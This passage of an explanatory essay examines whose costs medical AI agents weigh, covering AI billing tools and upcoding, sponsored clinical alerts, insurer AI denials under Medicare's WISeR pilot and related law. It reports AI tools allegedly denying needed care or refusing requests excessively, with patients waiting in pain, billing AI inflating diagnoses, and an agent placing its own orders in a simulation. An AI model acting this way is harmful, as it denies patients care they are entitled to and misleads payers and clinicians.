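This demonstration used one case and one older model, and the researchers chose a case on which reasonable doctors disagree. They contrast it with an eight-year-old who has a faulty growth hormone gene and very low levels, for whom treatment is uncontroversial. Changing the model's role would probably matter much less there. But Wachter thinks most clinical decisions have several defensible options. In those cases, a doctor who reads only the refusal will find good reasons in it and won't be able to tell that a different instruction would have produced the opposite advice.

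The boy's case concerns a treatment. The cost-saving prompts in the previous section are stronger evidence about tests because they changed orders across 200 visits. Assigning the model a role is also a vaguer instruction than "be parsimonious", since a role can change whose benefits the model counts as well as whose costs. For an insured patient with a 2% chance of disease, an agent acting for the insurer would decline the hypothetical test, while one acting for the patient would order it.

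Yu and colleagues consider users' ability to steer a model this way desirable, and it can help patients too. The boy's parents could ask a chatbot to argue their side, but they couldn't change the instruction in the hospital's or insurer's system.

### The hospital's settings and default orders

A hospital controls much of what surrounds the model, such as the sequence in which tests appear on the screen and the preferences used to complete a draft order. Oracle's ordering tool, described in the first section, uses an organization's preferences this way. The doctor sees the draft and can change it, but may not know that a preference was set for financial reasons. The patient usually sees neither the draft nor the preference.

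Kenneth Mandl, who directs the computational health informatics program at Boston Children's Hospital, has warned about decision support tuned to favor lucrative care. When several options are medically defensible, a hospital could list the one that pays best first, without falsifying anything.

The closest large body of evidence concerns billing. In September 2026 the Blue Cross Blue Shield Association, whose 31 member insurers cover more than 100 million people, published an estimate of what hospitals' AI billing tools had cost its members. *AI tools generated nearly $1 billion in extra costs* (Niasse, 2026) reports that more intensive billing for hospital stays added $942 million over 2024 and 2025, compared with 2023. About $653 million of this came from secondary conditions, meaning illnesses other than the one the hospital is treating. AI tools find these conditions by scanning the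 patient's records or listening to conversations with doctors, and insurers pay more for a stay that looks more complex.

Among patients who had major bowel surgery, for example, recorded cases of partial intestinal blockage rose by 55% between early 2023 and late 2025, and recorded cases of excess acid in the body rose by 33%. The association says treatment did not increase correspondingly. Hospitals did not give blood transfusions, a common treatment for anemia, more often when they diagnosed anemia. The association concludes that AI is finding more conditions to bill for and that patients are not sicker.

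Hospitals and vendors dispute this. Bot Mutiny's *Blue Cross Blue Shield Group Says Hospital AI Coding Tools Helped Add* (2026) quotes the American Hospital Association's reply that the analysis "lacks the context needed to meaningfully assess" the tools' effects. The association's *Artificial Intelligence and Coding Intensity* (2026) had called such accusations unsubstantiated a month before the estimate came out. LaPointe's *Insurers say AI could add billions in health costs. Billing companies disagree* (2026) reports that the companies that make the tools say the tools can correct years of under-documentation.

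The vendors have a point, since a hospital that fails to record a real illness is paid less than the rules entitle it to. Razia Hashmi, a vice president at the Blue Cross association, told reporters that some of the rise may be correct coding, though she thinks upcoding (billing for a more severe illness than the patient has) is more likely (Muoio, 2026, *Hospitals' use of AI coding tools cost BCBSA plans $942M more*).

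Both sides have money at stake, and the link to AI is inferred partly from timing. The Blue Cross Blue Shield Association's earlier *New BCBSA Research Suggests AI in Hospital Billing is Leading to Higher* put the nationwide cost at about $2.3 billion over three years, and the same objection applied to that estimate. Digital Health Insights noted that the research suggested but did not establish a connection between AI and higher costs. It is reasonable to believe that AI tools have raised hospitals' bills, but the $942 million figure is an estimate from an interested party.

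Even if the estimate is right, it isn't evidence of what Mandl warns about. If hospitals had tuned their software toward lucrative care, patients should have received more treatment, but Blue Cross complains that they didn't.

Billing tools could still affect how many tests hospitals order, because conditions such as anemia are found with blood tests. In the invented example, a hospital on a fixed payment loses $100 on each test. But the fixed payment for a stay often depends on the patient's diagnoses. Suppose one test in ten reveals a secondary condition that raises the payment by $3,000. Each test then brings in an average of $300, for a net gain of $200. Fixed payment, which was supposed to discourage needless tests, would then reward them. This is a prediction, since the Blue Cross findings concern diagnoses and treatments, not the number of tests.

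### Outside sponsors

The clearest documented case of a company buying influence over clinical software involves Practice Fusion, which supplied electronic health records to doctors. The Department of Justice's *Electronic Health Records Vendor to Pay $145 Million* describes what Practice Fusion admitted in 2020. It had asked a major opioid company for nearly $1 million to create an alert that would lead doctors to prescribe more extended-release opioids, and had promoted the alert as a good investment. The opioid company's marketing department paid for the alert and helped design it.

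The government also alleged that thirteen other arrangements with drug companies involved kickbacks. It said Practice Fusion let sponsors choose the guidelines behind an alert, set the criteria for when it appeared, and in some cases draft the wording. Practice Fusion settled these civil claims without a finding of liability. Between 2014 and 2019, doctors wrote many prescriptions after seeing sponsored alerts, though it is unclear how many they would have written anyway.

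The doctors could see the alert but had no reason to suspect that a marketing department had helped design it. The public can learn the details partly because the agreement with prosecutors required the company to publish documents about its conduct online. The agreement also required approval from an independent organization for any future sponsored alert.

The admitted scheme concerned prescriptions, but the same methods would work for tests. A sponsor that chooses the guideline and the trigger can decide which patients the software flags, without changing any price or λ. Suppose the maker of a treatment sponsors an alert that recommends the invented test for patients with a 1% chance of disease. The alert would look cautious. But if doctors treated everyone who tested positive, the sponsor would gain 108 customers for every 1,000 patients tested, although the right decision at 1% is to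 treat none of them.

Some current AI tools also depend on advertisers. OpenEvidence, which Wachter uses on clinical service, has been free to doctors and earned money from advertising. That isn't by itself evidence that advertisers influence the answers, and a labeled advertisement next to an answer is very different from an alert that a sponsor secretly helped to write. Still, the doctor can't tell from the screen whether the advertiser's money has affected the answer.

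### The insurer's approval step

An insurer can refuse to pay for the tests an agent orders, however well the agent serves the patient. Owens and Bettelheim describe a lawsuit against UnitedHealth by patients in Medicare Advantage plans, the privately run alternative to traditional Medicare, and their families. The plaintiffs accuse the company of using an AI tool called nH Predict in place of doctors to predict when rehabilitation or nursing care should end. UnitedHealth denies using nH Predict in coverage decisions. In a similar case against Humana, the plaintiffs say a predictive tool imposed a standard recovery time on patients who needed longer.

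These allegations concern rehabilitation, but the error they describe could also occur with tests. A prediction of what the average patient needs is a poor limit on the care an individual receives. For example, an insurer that paid for only one scan per illness because most patients need only one would fail a patient whose first scan was unclear.

On January 1, 2026, the Centers for Medicare & Medicaid Services (CMS), which runs Medicare, began a pilot that uses AI to review requests, called Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR). The pilot covers six states (New Jersey, Ohio, Oklahoma, Texas, Arizona and Washington) and is due to end on December 31, 2031, according to CMS's *WISeR Model Frequently Asked Questions*. The Congressional Research Service's *Overview of the Medicare Wasteful and Inappropriate Service Reduction (WISeR) Model* (2025) calls it one of the largest expansions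 of prior authorization in traditional Medicare's history.

The pilot covers more than a dozen kinds of procedure, including steroid injections for back pain and electrical nerve stimulators. Doctors can request approval in advance or have their claims reviewed before Medicare pays. Private technology companies do the reviews, and CMS invited them to use AI.

### How WISeR pays its contractors

A contractor earns money when it refuses a request and the refusal stands. According to CMS's *WISeR Model Payment Methodology*, the calculation starts from the average amount that Medicare spends on the service in that region:

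payment per refusal = average spending × discount × payment rate × quality adjustment

Fierce Healthcare's *Nonprofit Electronic Frontier Foundation sues CMS over AI prior authorization demonstration* reports that, according to the foundation, a contractor can receive as much as 20% of the savings. The contractor gets no such payment for approving a request.

CMS has added several safeguards. Contractors must apply Medicare's existing coverage rules, and a clinician must review every refusal. Doctors can resubmit a refused request as often as they like, but the contractor is paid only once per patient for each service, so it gains nothing by refusing the same request again. It loses the payment if the patient or doctor wins an appeal. The quality adjustment lowers the pay of contractors whose decisions are slow or inaccurate.

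The Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital-rights group, sued for records about the pilot and found that a low quality score cuts a contractor's payments by only 5% to 10%. If a procedure costs $1,000 and the contractor's share is the full 20%, a contractor with the worst score would still earn $180 for a refusal that stands. After spending $50 on a clinician's review of each case, the contractor would profit on average even if appeals or resubmissions overturned 70% of its refusals. The real incentive is weaker, because resubmissions also take time to process and CMS can withhold pay or remove a contractor from the pilot. But the quality adjustment alone wouldn't stop a contractor from refusing too much.

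CMS could have avoided this incentive. Hanson (2026) notes in *AI Companies Stand to Gain From Medicare Savings as Patients Fear* that the regional companies that normally process Medicare claims are reimbursed for the cost of their reviews, so refusing a claim doesn't increase their pay.

### What WISeR has done so far

The first results came out in October 2026. Hannah Neprash of the University of Minnesota and Michael Barnett of Brown University compared electronic health records from the pilot states with those from the rest of the country. In the first six months, patients in the pilot states received 15% fewer steroid injections than expected and nearly 20% fewer of the other targeted services, according to Brown University School of Public Health's *Medicare’s prior-authorization pilot led to an immediate drop in use of services* (2026).

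Levin-Scherz (2026), in *Prior authorization program decreased utilization of low value care*, adds that services outside the pilot did not change significantly, which makes a general decline in care an unlikely explanation. He also notes that the counts weren't limited to Medicare patients. If doctors changed only their care of Medicare patients, the drop among those patients was larger than the published one.

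Neprash says the researchers can't yet tell whether the care that patients missed was wasteful or necessary. The drop was largest in the first three months and then shrank, perhaps because doctors learned which requests would succeed or because contractors worked through the delays of a chaotic start.

Several sources report delays. Hanson reports that the New Jersey contractor had 459 cases awaiting a decision letter in early February. Some were 23 days old, although the contractor was supposed to make a first decision within three days. In an April survey of 16 hospitals in Washington State, approval alone took four to eight weeks for procedures that hospitals had previously completed in about two weeks. In the records that EFF obtained, doctors describe patients crying in pain while they waited. *Medicare’s AI Push Snarls Patients and Doctors in Errors and Delays* (Tahir, 2026) includes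 similar complaints from patients and doctors.

Two contractors refused more than 20,000 requests in the first three months, and one of them, Virtix Health, refused more than it approved. CMS told Virtix that its pattern of denials raised questions. Other contractors blamed technical problems and a rushed start. Hanson points out that the letters between CMS and the companies don't show that anyone lost necessary care. But a patient who waits six weeks in pain is harmed even if the request is eventually approved.

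Doctors and patients can see the contractors' incentive because the payment formula is public, but they can't see the AI systems that help make the decisions. CMS also learned in February that the Arizona contractor had sent no decision letters to doctors or patients.

WISeR covers treatments, but a June 2025 planning document that EFF obtained lists MRI scans among the services CMS might add. At the median Medicare price of $392 for a brain MRI, a contractor with a 20% share would earn up to $78 for each scan it refused, regardless of what the scan would have shown.

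The right to appeal would probably protect patients less well with scans than with injections. A patient who is refused an injection has a strong reason to appeal because they are still in pain, but a patient who is refused a scan doesn't know what it would have shown. If the missed disease appears two years later, the contractor may have kept its payment by then.

Congress could end the pilot before any of this happens. The temporary spending law that keeps it running expires on December 11, 2026, and the next one could cut off its money.

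### Does the buyer set the objective?

The way vendors charge gives some support to the idea that whoever buys the system sets its objective. Pfeffer and colleagues explain that hospitals' technology budgets are too small to cover the cost of developing medical AI, so vendors look for a share of the money that pays for care. Some charge for each use, which gives them a reason to encourage more use. Others take a share of the extra revenue or savings that their product produces for the buyer.

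Suppose that, in the invented example, a vendor takes 10% of what its client gains or saves. A fee-for-service hospital gains $800 from each test, so the vendor earns $80 for each test the agent adds. An insurer saves its $750 share of the price for each test the agent prevents, so the vendor could earn $75. A hospital on a fixed payment saves only $100 per test avoided, which gives the vendor $10. The test's $410 health benefit to a patient at 2% doesn't affect any of these payments.

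| Buyer | What its finances reward | Documented influence | Predicted influence on tests |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fee-for-service hospital | More tests | Some doctors ordered more scans after buying scanners, without AI | Agents list well-paid tests first |
| Hospital on a fixed payment | Fewer tests and more billable diagnoses per stay | More secondary diagnoses on bills, though the role of AI is disputed | Fewer tests, except those that find billable conditions |
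| Insurer | Fewer paid claims | An approval algorithm that users can adjust toward denials; the nH Predict claims are unproven | More refusals of expensive scans |
| Public system | Lower spending, within political limits | 15% to 20% fewer targeted services under WISeR | MRI scans may need approval |
| Patient | Better health and a lower bill | None in the cases here | More tests, if the seller profits from frequent use |

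The buyer's influence has limits, though. A hospital on a fixed payment wants fewer tests, but if it installs a general-purpose model without changing the prompt, the model will probably order far more tests than the hospital's doctors do. The developer's training then costs the hospital money, and the hospital can write a better prompt only if it notices the problem.

Someone other than the buyer can also pay to influence what an agent recommends. The doctors who used Practice Fusion's records software gained nothing from the opioid alert, and the company that paid for it didn't treat any patients. The insurer's rules also affect which tests are worth recommending, because even a fee-for-service hospital that tunes its agent toward revenue earns nothing from a scan that the insurer refuses to cover.

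WISeR shows that a buyer can write the payment formula and still lose control of the decisions. CMS did not change Medicare's coverage rules, but within weeks it was questioning how its own contractors applied them. According to Hanson, the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programs for Congress, concluded that the document launching the pilot "effectively transfers decision-making authority" over certain claims to the companies.

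Buyers choose among objectives that developers have already partly set, and anyone who pays based on the agent's decisions can then shift those objectives. Buyers have the most control when they write the prompt or tie the vendor's pay to particular results. They have the least control over training, which affects every customer of the same model.

What keeps a seller in business can differ from what patients want, even when patients buy the tool themselves. Owens and Bettelheim report Wachter's view that the chatbots patients consult for health advice are built "to be sticky", that is, to keep people using them, and not necessarily to improve people's health. Suggesting another test gives a worried user a reason to come back with the result. If the chatbot correctly advises the man with back pain to wait six weeks, he has little reason to open it again until then.

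## What the law allows the objective to contain

No US law specifies whose costs the maker of a diagnostic agent must count. Several laws each restrict one part of the objective, such as the exchange rate, a sponsor's payments or an insurer's use of AI. Most predate diagnostic agents, so how they apply to one is partly inference.

### The exchange rate in American law

The Social Security Act's *Exclusions From Coverage and Medicare as Secondary Payer* bars Medicare from paying for care that is not "reasonable and necessary for the diagnosis or treatment of illness or injury", but that clause doesn't mention cost. A 2010 provision, the U.S. Code's *Limitations on certain uses of comparative clinical effectiveness research*, bars the health secretary from using a threshold of dollars per quality-adjusted life year (QALY) to decide Medicare coverage, payment or incentives. Medicare therefore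 couldn't refuse to cover a scan because it costs more than $100,000 per QALY gained, and it presumably couldn't have a contractor's AI apply that test either.

The ban covers only an explicit threshold. Medicare can still set budgets or pay contractors for refusals, and both imply an exchange rate between dollars and health. The clinic's budget cut, for example, lowered its price for a QALY from $73,000 to $17,000. The provision also binds only the secretary and a federally backed research institute, so a private insurer, a hospital or a developer can set λ at 0.00001 QALYs per dollar without violating it.

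A newer rule applies to hospitals. Suppose the $50,000 benefit of treatment in the invented example is an extra half-year of life, valued at $100,000 per QALY. For a patient whose disability lowers her quality-of-life score to 0.6, the same half-year counts as 0.3 QALYs, or $30,000. If the harm of needless treatment stays at $5,000, the test's calculated value at a 2% chance of disease falls from $410 to $50. An agent that counted the test's cost as $300 would order it for a nondisabled patient but not for her, though both have the same risk and would gain the same extra months.

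*Nondiscrimination on the Basis of Disability in Programs or Activities* (2024), a rule from the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), applies to organizations that receive federal health money, including nearly all hospitals. Its section in the Code of Federal Regulations, *Value assessment methods* (2024), bars them from denying people care, or giving them an unequal chance of it, by using a tool that discounts the value of extending life on the basis of disability. The ban covers "contractual, licensing, or other arrangements", so a hospital can't avoid it by licensing the agent from someone else.

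A developer could comply by valuing every added year of life equally, which would bring the disabled patient's test back to $410. The section doesn't set a value for a year of life, so an agent that put a very low value on everyone's years wouldn't violate it.

### England's public threshold

In England, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence (NICE) decides whether new treatments are worth their cost to the National Health Service (NHS). Its technology appraisals now use a published standard range of £25,000 to £35,000 per quality-adjusted life year (QALY), up from £20,000 to £30,000. The change took effect on April 1, 2026, according to *NICE committee decisions and reasoning around acceptable ICERs* (an ICER is the cost of each extra QALY). A test that gains the average patient 0.01 QALYs would be worth up to £350 at the top of the new range, compared with £300 before.

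In an answer recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Prescription Drugs* (2026), the health minister Baroness Merron said the government had agreed to the increase as part of a pharmaceuticals trade deal with the United States. New evidence about health had little to do with it. The government also gave ministers the power to set the threshold. In *Changes to NICE regulations* (2026), the health department (DHSC) argues that the threshold is "a matter of public policy" and therefore a decision for the elected government. Many of the 203 people and organizations that responded to its consultation feared political interference.

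The new range applies mainly to medicines. When NICE set out its plans for the change, the government had not yet decided whether the range would also apply to NICE's guidelines and its program for devices and other health technology, where much of its advice on tests appears. Until the government extends the range to them, NICE can hold a test to a stricter exchange rate than a drug.

NICE's manual also defines its perspective, which includes costs to the NHS and publicly funded social services, and health effects on patients and, where relevant, their carers. It excludes patients' lost wages. An earlier version, *The reference case*, explains that NICE doesn't set the NHS budget and that its appraisals should offer guidance on using that budget efficiently. Some respondents to the consultation wanted ministers to be able to order a broader perspective, but the government declined to take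 that power.

NICE's threshold applies to whole technologies and doesn't set the λ inside an agent that an English hospital buys. But the public can compare the agent's λ with that threshold, and the agent's perspective on costs with NICE's.

### Payments behind a recommendation

The federal Anti-Kickback Statute makes it a crime to knowingly and willfully pay or accept anything of value in return for ordering or recommending care that a federal program such as Medicare pays for. The maximum prison sentence is ten years. Because the statute covers recommendations as well as orders, it can apply to software companies, as it did to Practice Fusion over its opioid alert. If a scan center paid a developer $20 for each Medicare patient the agent referred to it, the center and the developer could both be prosecuted.

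The vendor in the previous section that earns $80 for each test its agent adds might also be at legal risk, since Medicare pays for some of those tests. Whether the payment is a kickback would depend on the contract's details and the parties' intent.

The statute doesn't stop a hospital from tuning its own agent to favor tests that pay well, because no outsider is paying for the recommendation. Ordering tests that patients don't need and billing Medicare for them can still be fraud, but fraud is hard to prove when several options are medically defensible.

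Another federal law addresses undertesting by penalizing hospitals that pay doctors to limit medically necessary care for Medicare or Medicaid patients. But a hospital that receives a fixed payment could get much the same result by raising λ in its agent, without paying any doctor.

### What developers no longer have to disclose

Until now, the rules for electronic health records have made some of these interests visible. Federal certification is voluntary, but more than 96% of hospitals use certified products, according to Mintz's *HHS, ONC HTI-1 Final Rule Introduces New Transparency Requirements for Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Since January 2025, certified software with a predictive tool has had to give users 31 facts about that tool, including who built it, who paid for it and how well it works, according to Nonalgorithmic's *Who is exposed when the label comes off?* (2026).

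That duty ends on December 28, 2026. The Office of the National Coordinator for Health Information Technology (ONC), which runs the program, removed it in October in a rule called HTI-5, along with the duty to manage the tools' risks. ONC's proposal, *Health Data, Technology, and Interoperability*, would have dropped 34 of the program's 60 criteria. ONC dropped 14, as Vaidya (2026) reports in *ONC cuts health IT certification criteria in HTI-5 final rule*, but it still removed the AI disclosure requirements. Pennic (2026), in *ONC Finalizes HTI-5 Deregulatory Rule to Cut $1.55B in Health IT Compliance*, lists the source of an algorithm's funding among the details that developers no longer have to display.

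ONC argued that clinicians rarely opened the disclosures during care and that the cost of compliance discouraged investment. The Practice Fusion case gives this argument some support. Even before the AI rules, certified software had to let users see who funded an alert, according to ONC's *Decision Support Interventions (DSI) and Predictive Models* (2023). A requirement of this kind was already in force when Practice Fusion sold its alert, and it didn't prevent the scheme.

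Most of the public comments on the proposal opposed the removal. Nonalgorithmic reports that some commenters thought the real readers were the hospital staff who choose and oversee software. This seems right to me, because a doctor on a night shift won't look up who funded a tool, but a purchasing committee that learned a drug company had funded it could refuse to install it.

The duty was also limited to predictive tools that a developer supplied as part of a certified product, as ONC's *Decision support* explains, so it did not cover a separate app on a doctor's phone. For alerts based on guidelines, ONC's *Decision support interventions* (2025) calls for information on the funding source of the "technical implementation". This would identify a company that paid to build the alert, but might not identify one that later paid for each referral.

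### Limits on the insurer's AI

California's SB 1120, in force since January 2025, regulates how health insurers use AI to decide whether care is medically necessary. The software must consider the patient's own medical history and circumstances, and it can't rely solely on data about groups of patients. This requirement addresses the kind of error alleged in the lawsuits against UnitedHealth and Humana. Only a licensed doctor or another qualified health professional can refuse, delay or change care on grounds of medical necessity.

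Other states have similar laws. Texas bars insurers' reviewers from using an automated system to make any part of a decision to refuse care, while Nebraska bars them from refusing care based solely on AI. These laws don't apply to health plans in which the employer pays workers' medical bills directly, because federal law exempts those plans from state insurance rules. Such plans cover most Americans who get insurance through a job.

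According to Nonalgorithmic, the AI in Medicare's WISeR pilot approved 62% of requests in Texas, and the share rose to 84% after clinicians reviewed the rest. The clinicians therefore approved more than half of the requests that the AI had not. Although SB 1120 requires a qualified person to make each refusal, it doesn't restrict the objective of an insurer's software. An insurer can still build an AI that picks out the most expensive scans for review, as long as the software meets the law's other conditions.

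### When the software is a medical device

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) doesn't regulate all software that recommends tests. Under a 2016 law, such software escapes regulation as a medical device if it meets four conditions:

- It doesn't analyze medical images, or signals such as an ECG trace.
- It displays or analyzes medical information, such as a patient's record or a guideline.
- It gives its recommendations to a health professional, not to a patient.
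- It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that they don't have to rely mainly on the software.

An agent may therefore need no FDA review if it reads the record, suggests an MRI and explains why. One that interprets the scan itself, advises patients directly or places its own orders probably falls outside the exemption. In January 2026, the FDA revised its guidance and relaxed its approach to software that offers a single recommendation when only one option is clinically appropriate.

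None of the four conditions concerns cost, but another part of the same law mentions cost when it excludes some software from FDA regulation. Programs that analyze past claims to predict cost-effectiveness, or that determine whether a patient is eligible for benefits, count as administrative support, not devices.

The fourth condition could still matter for an agent with a hidden λ. If the agent ranks an ultrasound above an MRI partly because the ultrasound is cheaper, price is part of the basis for the recommendation, and a doctor who sees only the medical reasons can't fully review that basis. This is a reasonable reading of the law, but the FDA has not adopted it.

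In the European Union, software that supports diagnosis usually needs an outside assessment as a medical device, which makes it "high-risk" under the EU's AI Act. Developers of high-risk systems must manage risks, check their data, keep technical records, tell users about the systems' limits and design them so that people can oversee them. Separate high-risk categories cover emergency triage and software that public bodies use to decide who is eligible for health care.

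These duties don't apply yet. An amendment in force since July 2026 postponed them to December 2, 2027, for the listed uses, such as triage, and to August 2, 2028, for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices. In December 2025 the European Commission proposed that the duties no longer apply directly to medical devices, so an agent's developer can't be sure that the 2028 date will matter.

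### Liability for the test nobody ordered

In American malpractice law, a doctor must generally do what a reasonably competent doctor would do in the same circumstances. This doesn't require every possible test. A doctor who follows the guidelines in sending a patient with back pain home without a scan has a good defense.

Saving someone else's money is a much weaker defense. In *Wickline v. State of California* (1986), California's public insurer had approved only half of the extra hospital days a doctor requested, and the patient later lost her leg. The court did not hold the insurer liable. It wrote that a doctor who follows a payer's limits without protest, against their own medical judgment, remains responsible for the patient.

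The law treats the patient's own costs differently, because she can refuse a test. In *Truman v. Thomas* (1980), a woman repeatedly declined a Pap smear, partly because of the cost, and died of cervical cancer. California's Supreme Court held that her doctor had a duty to explain the risk of refusing. An agent that dropped a test without telling the patient, because she would owe $300, would deny her the information she needs to decide.

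Courts have occasionally compared the cost of a precaution with the harm it prevents. Judge Learned Hand gave the classic formula in a 1947 case about a barge: a person is negligent if

burden of the precaution < probability of harm × size of the harm

Washington's Supreme Court reasoned this way about a test in *Helling v. Carey* (1974). Eye doctors did not routinely test patients under 40 for glaucoma, which affected about one in 25,000 of them. The court found two doctors negligent anyway, because the pressure test was simple, cheap and harmless. If losing one's sight is a $1 million harm (an invented figure), the formula justifies spending up to $40 per patient. But it leaves out false alarms. If 1% of healthy patients tested positive, there would be about 250 false alarms for each real case. Few other courts have followed *Helling*, and malpractice cases still depend mostly on professional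 custom.

The law lets organizations profit from testing less. In *Pegram v. Herdrich* (2000), a doctor in a physician-owned health plan found an inflamed mass in a woman's abdomen and made her wait eight days for an ultrasound at a clinic the plan staffed, more than 50 miles away. Her appendix burst during the wait. She won $35,000 for malpractice, but the US Supreme Court rejected her separate claim that the plan had breached a federal duty of loyalty by rewarding its doctors for limiting care. The Court reasoned that any such plan has to ration care.

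For a developer, these rules make a missed test a greater legal risk than an unneeded one. A patient injured by a missed test can sue, while an unneeded test usually costs little and an insurer pays most of it. Doctors ordered far fewer tests for soldiers who couldn't sue, which suggests that they respond strongly to this risk. American courts have decided little about when a developer is liable for an AI's advice. Europe's new product liability rules, which EU countries must adopt by December 9, 2026, explicitly treat software as a product. They provide compensation to people for injuries but not to insurers for wasted scans, so they also make missed tests the greater risk for developers.

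### Orders without a doctor

Utah has gone furthest in letting an AI make medical decisions alone, in its pilots with Doctronic and Nolla. Nolla's AI can choose only from a short list of topical acne treatments. A physician must approve each prescription for the first 100 patients. After that, the AI prescribes without prior approval, and a physician reviews its decisions afterward up to the 500th patient, then checks a weekly sample.

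Neither pilot covers diagnostic tests, and there is no well-documented case of another government letting an AI order them without a clinician's authority. Medicare also generally pays for a test only if the clinician treating the patient ordered it. If an agent like MIRA, which placed its own orders in a simulated hospital, did the same in a real one, the hospital would be unable to bill Medicare for those tests.

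Some tests can be started without a doctor ordering each one. Doctors can approve a protocol in advance that lets nurses start certain tests, and a hospital might try to have an agent trigger such orders, with a doctor still responsible for them. Many states also let people buy some blood tests without a doctor. A chatbot can tell a user which ones to get, and the user then usually pays the whole price.

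### Does anyone have to state whose costs count?

In the United States, none of these rules requires it. California comes closest to requiring that patients learn about a financial motive. In *Moore v. Regents of the University of California* (1990), the state's Supreme Court held that a doctor who seeks consent to a procedure must disclose personal financial interests that might affect their judgment. But a doctor can't disclose a λ they don't know about, and the hospital's interest in the agent's settings isn't a personal interest of the doctor's. SB 1120 lets regulators inspect an insurer's software, but doesn't require the insurer to tell patients how the software weighs money against health.

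The EU's AI Act comes closest to covering the objective itself. A high-risk system's technical file must describe "what the system is designed to optimise for" and how much its different parameters matter. For a cost-aware agent, an honest description would have to include the cost term. However, the file goes to regulators and outside assessors, not to doctors or patients. The Act also doesn't specifically require developers to state whose costs the system counts, so a developer might write only "accurate diagnosis at reasonable cost".

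An American hospital can ask how an agent counts costs before buying it. Nonalgorithmic advises hospitals to write the 31 abolished disclosures into their purchase contracts and to require them again with every update of the model. Those disclosures would identify who paid for the tool, but they never included the exchange rate, the source of the prices or the party whose costs the agent counts, so the hospital would have to add those three items itself.

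## Proposals for whose costs should count

A hospital that asks a vendor for those three items still has to decide which answers it wants. Some proposals would have an agent count only the patient's interests, some would have it count everyone's, and some would leave the choice to the patient or the doctor. The patient with a 2% chance of disease in the worked example is a good case for comparing them, because the parties disagree about whether to test her. The test's health benefit to her is worth $410. She pays $150 of the $900 price, and her insurer pays the other $750. The hospital spends $100 to perform the test.

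### Loyalty to the patient alone

The simplest proposal gives money no weight at all:

objective = the patient's expected health gain

The best-known statement of this view is *The Doctor's Master* (1984) by Norman Levinsky, who chaired the department of medicine at Boston University. He wrote that physicians must "do everything they believe may benefit each patient without regard to cost", and compared the doctor to a defense lawyer, who must make every legitimate effort for the client however expensive the trial becomes.

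Ubel (2002) rejects this view in *Physicians, Thou Shalt Ration* but presents the case for it fairly. Patients know less than their doctors, depend on them, and have a lot at stake, so a doctor owes them more than a mechanic owes a customer. A patient who suspects that her doctor is saving money may also hold back symptoms or risky habits, which makes her care worse. And the savings may go to an insurance company rather than to other patients.

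An agent built this way would order the $900 test for the patient at 2%. It would also order it for a patient at 1.2%, whose expected health gain is worth only $46. For that patient, the test costs almost $2 million per QALY.

Ubel objects that no health system can afford this and no doctor practices it. He guesses that even Levinsky doesn't order a thyroid test for every patient every few months, as he would if money were irrelevant. Ubel therefore defends bedside rationing. He and Susan Goold define it as a doctor withholding a beneficial service because of its cost to someone other than the patient (quoted in *Bedside rationing by general practitioners*). He and Robert Arnold had made the same case in a 1995 article, which Witlen (2003) summarizes in *Physicians' Role in Cost Containment*.

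Many doctors seem to agree with him. Ubel and David Asch presented 1,000 American internists with a case in which a doctor offers a cheaper but less effective screening test for colon cancer to save society money. Only 20% thought this inappropriate. The internists were evenly split on whether to call it rationing.

Defenders of loyalty can reply that a health system should first stop paying for useless care. Jon Tilburt and Christine Cassel, whom Frakt quotes in *Rationing vs parsimonious medicine*, distinguish rationing from "parsimonious medicine". Rationing takes something useful from one patient for the sake of others, while parsimonious medicine avoids care that doesn't benefit the patient. Weiner and Rice, in *Cutting Healthcare Costs without Rationing at the Bedside*, a commentary on Ubel's paper, argue that his examples of wasteful care call for educating doctors, not for rationing.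 Brody (2012), in *From an Ethics of Rationing to an Ethics of Waste Avoidance*, describes a wider shift in American medical ethics toward this framing.

A parsimonious agent would not order the test for a patient at 1%, because no result would change her treatment, but would order it for the patient at 2%. A loyal agent that calculated correctly would do the same. Loyalty therefore costs less than it sounds, and the evidence on unnecessary laboratory tests suggests that the savings from skipping tests that cannot change treatment could be large. But the parsimony rule does not settle whether to order expensive tests with a small real benefit, the kind Ubel writes about.

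Ubel's answer for the patient at 2% depends on what counts as a saving. He justifies rationing by the need to save society's resources, and her test uses only $100 of those. A doctor who refused the test because of its $900 price would mostly be leaving money with the insurer that would otherwise go to the hospital. If Ubel counts only resources, he and Levinsky should both order the test.

AI weakens one of Ubel's main arguments that doctors must ration at the bedside, which is that detailed rules are unmanageable. At one hospital where he worked, doctors needed a gastroenterologist's approval to prescribe an expensive stomach drug, and the gastroenterologists grew so tired of the calls that they told colleagues to just write down that they had approval. Software can apply a detailed rule to each patient with almost no added work, which reduces the need for individual discretion.

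It also weakens an objection to rationing in *Bedside Rationing by Physicians*, another commentary on his paper, that most doctors lack the time and expertise to weigh costs against benefits properly and that their decisions would be arbitrary and discriminatory. An agent has the time, and it can at least apply the same weight to every patient. The commentary's other objection, that rationing betrays the patient's trust, applies to an agent as much as to a doctor.

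The American Medical Association's *Physician Stewardship of Health Care Resources* (2022) puts the individual patient's well-being first but also requires doctors to be "prudent stewards" of shared resources, and it considers the two duties compatible. The American College of Physicians' *New ACP paper addresses ethical use of AI in medical practice* (2026) calls for AI tools that preserve doctors' judgment and are used in patients' best interests. A developer could cite either document to justify a wide range of values for λ.

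### The patient's health and the patient's money

Loyalty to the patient can also mean looking after her bank account:

objective = the patient's expected health gain − what the patient pays

The argument for counting the patient's bill is that patients care about it. A test that is worth $410 to an uninsured woman's health but costs her $2,400 serves her poorly. Withholding it for her sake isn't bedside rationing by Ubel and Goold's definition, because the money saved is hers.

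However, this objective gives uninsured patients fewer tests, as the earlier comparison of the parties' costs showed. Among patients with the same insurance, it can also give poorer patients fewer tests, because each dollar may matter more to them. Suppose two patients each have a 2% risk and would each pay $150, but a dollar matters three times as much to one because she is poor. Her $150 then counts as $450, which exceeds the $410 benefit, so the agent would order the test only for the richer patient. Tilburt and Cassel say the American system already rations care by ability to pay, which they consider harder to justify than rationing scarce organs.

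A defender could reply that the poorer woman would be better off keeping her $150 than paying for a test she can't afford. That may be true, but the agent probably lacks the information to tell. It has data on her insurance plan and perhaps her postal code, but not on her savings, her other bills or whether her sister would lend her the money. When patients pay the difference, Ubel advises doctors to talk with them about how they want to spend their money.

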